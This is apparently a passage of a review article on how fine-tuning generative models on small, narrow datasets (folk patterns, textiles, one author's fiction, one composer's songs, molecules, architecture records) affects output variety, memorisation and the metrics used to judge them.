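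Drug designers can also want narrow output. *Structural optimization of drug molecules with incrementally trained language models* deals with improving a known scaffold, the core structure that a family of molecules shares. A generator that proposed unrelated molecules would not help with this task. Narrow output is also useful for matching a company's house style or drawing a comic-book character whom readers have to recognise in every panel. But users usually want some variation, such as new poses for the character or new side groups on the scaffold.

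Narrow output is unhelpful when people want ideas. *DesignBridge* (2026) describes a system for fashion designers that depends on visually varied suggestions. One designer who tested GPT-4o for it complained that "every image looked nearly identical" when they repeated a prompt. GPT-4o is a general-purpose model, so a narrow dataset can't explain the complaint. *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (2025) similarly found that text generators repeated the same themes whatever the details of the design brief.

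Variety also matters in data augmentation, where generated examples supplement scarce real ones in training another model. When Kim and colleagues trained image classifiers on generated pictures, they found that near-copies added little. *Synthetic plant disease image generation to improve segmentation tasks in low-resource settings* trained a separate Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapter for each plant disease, using only 15 pictures and 1,000 steps. That is not far above the ten images that every method copied in the microscopy study. *A Critical Assessment of Generative Models for Synthetic Data Augmentation*, a study of chest X-rays, warns that DreamBooth can overfit and that the diversity of its images is still limited. The researchers stopped training early for that reason.

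### Heritage patterns

Zhang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Transformation of artistic style and innovative design of oriental folk patterns*, trained an adapter on woodcut New Year pictures from Zhuxian Town in China. They collected 300 pictures, kept 210 that were clear and typical, and chose 50 for training, balanced so that no category dominated. The final adapter had a rank of 128 and an α of 64. Training used each picture 144 times, in nine rounds of 16 repeats. The starting model already produced New Year pictures from another town, Mianzhu.

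The team trained four versions and chose the last. It judged them on style, image quality, response to the prompt and stability of the training loss, none of which measures variety. Forty people also ranked the features of the pictures, and the team used the rankings to weight the keywords. Symmetrical composition and door gods (guardian figures) were among the features ranked most characteristic. A model that drew much the same symmetrical door god every time could therefore have done well.

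Simanjuntak, Purba and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Cultural Heritage Textiles*, worked with 88 motifs from Ulos, the traditional cloth of the Batak people of Sumatra. They rotated, flipped and brightened or darkened the images to make 299, which added training examples but no new designs. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Protogen, a model with a background in stylised illustration. Their training objective was

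diffusion loss + λ · average of minᵢ d(generated motif, training motif i)

The added term is the distance d from a generated motif to the nearest training motif. Simanjuntak and colleagues say that its weight λ balances novelty against authenticity. But the term shrinks as outputs approach a training motif and is zero for an exact copy, so increasing λ can only discourage novelty. Zhao and colleagues instead trained face generators to push outputs away from the training pictures.

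Protogen's FID fell to about 21 during training, compared with 220 for Stable Diffusion, but copies of the real motifs would also score well. To make new designs, the team gave the model an existing motif and set a "strength", which controls how far the result can differ from that motif. Higher strengths produced more varied but less realistic motifs.

In one test at the lowest strength, Protogen's FID stayed at 58.8 across all eight guidance settings, and its Inception Score, which combines recognisability and diversity, was also constant. Changing the guidance normally changes the picture, so the model may have been producing almost the same motifs each time. The team describes these outputs as more stable but less diverse.

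*A Lightweight Diffusion Framework for Cultural Pattern Generation Using LoRA* reports similar work on Atlas textiles. It scores the results with three measures of image similarity, and an exact copy of the original would get a perfect score on all three.

| Project | Original pictures | Passes through the data | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Year pictures | 50 | 144 | 0.0001 |
| Ulos motifs | 88 | 50 | 0.00001 |
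| Atlas textiles | 103 | 100 | 0.0008 |

The learning rates differ by a factor of 80, so the number of passes alone is a poor measure of how far each model moved from its base. These settings may not work for a different model or dataset. Few of the reports discuss the adapter weight. *Aided design of bridge aesthetics based on Stable Diffusion fine-tuning* (2024) used a rank-32 adapter, trained for 1,000 steps, at the full weight of 1. It calls the resulting bridges "unconstrained and imaginative" and supports this with example pictures.

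*A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) provides more direct evidence of copying. The researchers trained adapters on sets of 15 or three images and captioned each image automatically. When prompted with those captions, models using the three-image adapters produced memorised versions of the training images. This fits Merger and Goldt's suggestion that a detailed caption can restrict a model to a single training image. A designer who tests an adapter only with new prompts could miss the copying.

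### Fiction in one author's style

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each, and trained the model to write the excerpt from the description. The costs they report imply roughly 1 to 11 million training tokens per author, so each dataset was homogeneous but not tiny.

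Readers compared the models' excerpts with ones by writers from leading creative writing programmes, without knowing which were which. Readers with the same training as those writers preferred the AI's style about 74% of the time and its quality 58% of the time. For other college-educated readers, the figures were 80% and 70%. When the researchers only prompted AI models with sample excerpts, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing.

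Fine-tuning on one author can also make a chatbot's prose less generic, even though the data are much narrower than its original training data. An AI detector flagged 97% of the excerpts from prompted models as AI-written, but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. After fine-tuning, clichés also no longer helped to explain which excerpts readers disliked.

But each tuned model contributed only one excerpt to the comparison, so readers could not tell whether it repeated itself. Their preferences were almost unrelated to the size of an author's body of work, though this does not show whether more text makes the outputs more varied.

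Chakrabarty and colleagues checked that the excerpts did not repeat passages from the fine-tuning data, and found little overlap in wording with the original excerpts. That check may not be enough for other uses of such models, because Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that fine-tuning on novels can also make language models reproduce text from books outside the fine-tuning set.

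### Songs by one composer

He, Malandro and Shadle (2025), in *The Florence Price Art Song Dataset and Piano Accompaniment Generator*, report when variety began to fall during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a music model with 192 million parameters on 112 songs by Price, an American composer of the early twentieth century. The model receives a melody and writes a piano part for it. One pass through the songs took about 2.7 training steps, and they saved the model every ten passes.

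The researchers listened to accompaniments the model generated for melodies outside the training set and judged it best after 100 passes through the training data. From 150 passes, its accompaniments to a given melody became noticeably less varied. Forgetting appeared at the same checkpoint, as the model began to ignore the control tokens that let a user request properties such as denser notes.

A comparison model, trained on about 1,250 songs by nineteenth-century composers, developed both problems after 170 passes of about 80 steps each. The model trained on the larger collection took over 30 times as many steps before its output became less varied. Bonnaire and colleagues measured a similar delay in diffusion models, but the music result rests on two models and on human listening.

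The usual measurements, including validation loss, note density and two measures of pitch spread, gave the team no clear signal of when to stop training. Raising the temperature to 1.5 for rhythm, while leaving it at 1 for pitch, kept the accompaniments varied and let the team train for longer.

Two of the researchers then compared accompaniments without knowing which model had written them. They judged the Price model closer to her style in 82 of 137 pairs for her own melodies and 99 of 137 for popular ones. For each of her own melodies, the team retrained the model without that song, so it couldn't have copied the real accompaniment from its fine-tuning data. But 46% of the Price model's accompaniments had no audible errors, compared with 57% for the comparison model.

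*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) reports that few developers of music systems measure copying. It cites evidence that memorisation in audio diffusion models grows as training sets shrink, so training on a small collection by one composer or band needs particular care.

### Novel and unique molecules

Chemists have standard measures for repetition and copying. Salij, Ullberg and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Chemical Language Models for Energetic Materials Discovery*, trained a model on about 8 million general compounds, written as strings of text. They then fine-tuned it for 20 passes on about 17,000 energetic compounds, a class that includes explosives. One version used LoRA at rank 8, and another retrained only the first, last and output layers. The team reports that the generated molecules were generally novel and unique, using these definitions:

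- Uniqueness is the share of valid outputs that differ from one another.
- Novelty is the share that do not appear in the training data.
- Internal diversity is 1 minus the average similarity between outputs.

Uniqueness and novelty metrics check only for exact matches. A thousand molecules that each differ from the same training compound by a single atom could score 100% on both, although a chemist would see them as minor variations. Their internal diversity score would be low.

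High uniqueness and novelty scores can also mean that specialisation has failed. *NPGPT* (2024), which fine-tuned two models to generate compounds like those found in nature, warns that molecules that look almost random can score highly on both. It therefore also measured the distance between the generated molecules and real natural products, using a chemical counterpart of FID.

### Missing comparisons and unpublished failures

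A change in measured diversity can be misleading without a suitable baseline. *How Far Can Chord-Symbol Time-Series Adaptation Carry Genre Identity?* (2026) trained LoRA adapters to write chord sequences in different genres. The adapters seemed to increase variety, because the share of outputs with low diversity fell from 70.6% to 43.6%. But most of the prompts for the starting model contained genre labels that were not in its training data. For rock, the only target label that was, 43.3% of the starting model's outputs had low diversity, compared with 40.0% for the rock adapter, a difference of one sample out of 30.

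Zhang and colleagues generated New Year pictures with and without their adapter but compared only the style. *PEFT Strategies for Human–AI Co-Creation in Architectural Morphogenesis* has a stronger design, with a baseline, three adapted versions of Stable Diffusion, and measures of both fidelity and diversity.

Successful projects are also more likely to be published. A designer whose adapter keeps producing the same print will probably change the settings and try again, and some teams already train several versions and report the best one. Published settings therefore show that an approach can work, but not how often it fails.

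### Ten small models for software architecture

In *Exploring the Reasoning Depth of Small Language Models in Software Architecture*, Vo, Tran and colleagues (2026) tuned ten models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on architecture decision records, documents that describe a software design problem and the solution the developers chose. They trained rank-16 LoRA adapters for ten passes on 76 records and tested them on another 19. They reported results for all ten models, including those that got worse.

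Each model wrote three solutions per problem, and the diversity score is the average distance between their embeddings. A Gemini model scored compliance from 0 to 100, based on how well a solution matched the human decision and good practice. The table compares the models before fine-tuning, when they were prompted without examples, with the same models after fine-tuning.

| Model | Diversity | Compliance |
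|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.40 → 0.38 | 45.4 → 47.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 → 0.44 | 53.9 → 53.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.34 → 0.40 | 65.4 → 58.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 → 0.38 | 66.9 → 54.2 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.30 → 0.45 | 60.5 → 46.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.27 → 0.36 | 62.4 → 57.4 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.50 → 0.52 | 66.4 → 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.37 → 0.43 | 56.3 → 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.28 → 0.43 | 71.7 → 56.1 |
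| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.54 → 0.44 | 51.1 → 50.8 |

After fine-tuning, eight of the ten diversity scores lay between 0.38 and 0.45. The models had become similar to one another in how much their answers varied, and eight of them gave more varied answers than before.

Much of the added variety was probably unhelpful, since compliance fell in nine models. Diversity rose most in OLMo-2-1B and Qwen2.5-3B, whose compliance fell by 14 and 16 points. Phi-3-mini's compliance fell even more with almost no change in diversity, so the two scores don't reliably change together. Vo and colleagues associate high diversity in untuned small models with hallucination, but Phi-3-mini had the second-highest diversity and the third-highest compliance before tuning.

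Before fine-tuning, Phi-3-mini scored 66.4 without examples in its prompt and 72.1, its best score, with two example records. After fine-tuning, it scored 47.8, which is 18.6 points below its score without examples and 24.3 points below its best.

These figures come from 19 test problems and an AI judge whose scores the team did not check against those of human architects, so small differences mean little. Each problem has only one recorded human decision, so we can't tell how varied a good set of solutions should be. Prompting was still the safer choice for these models, since two examples in the prompt raised compliance in four of the ten, while fine-tuning raised it in one.
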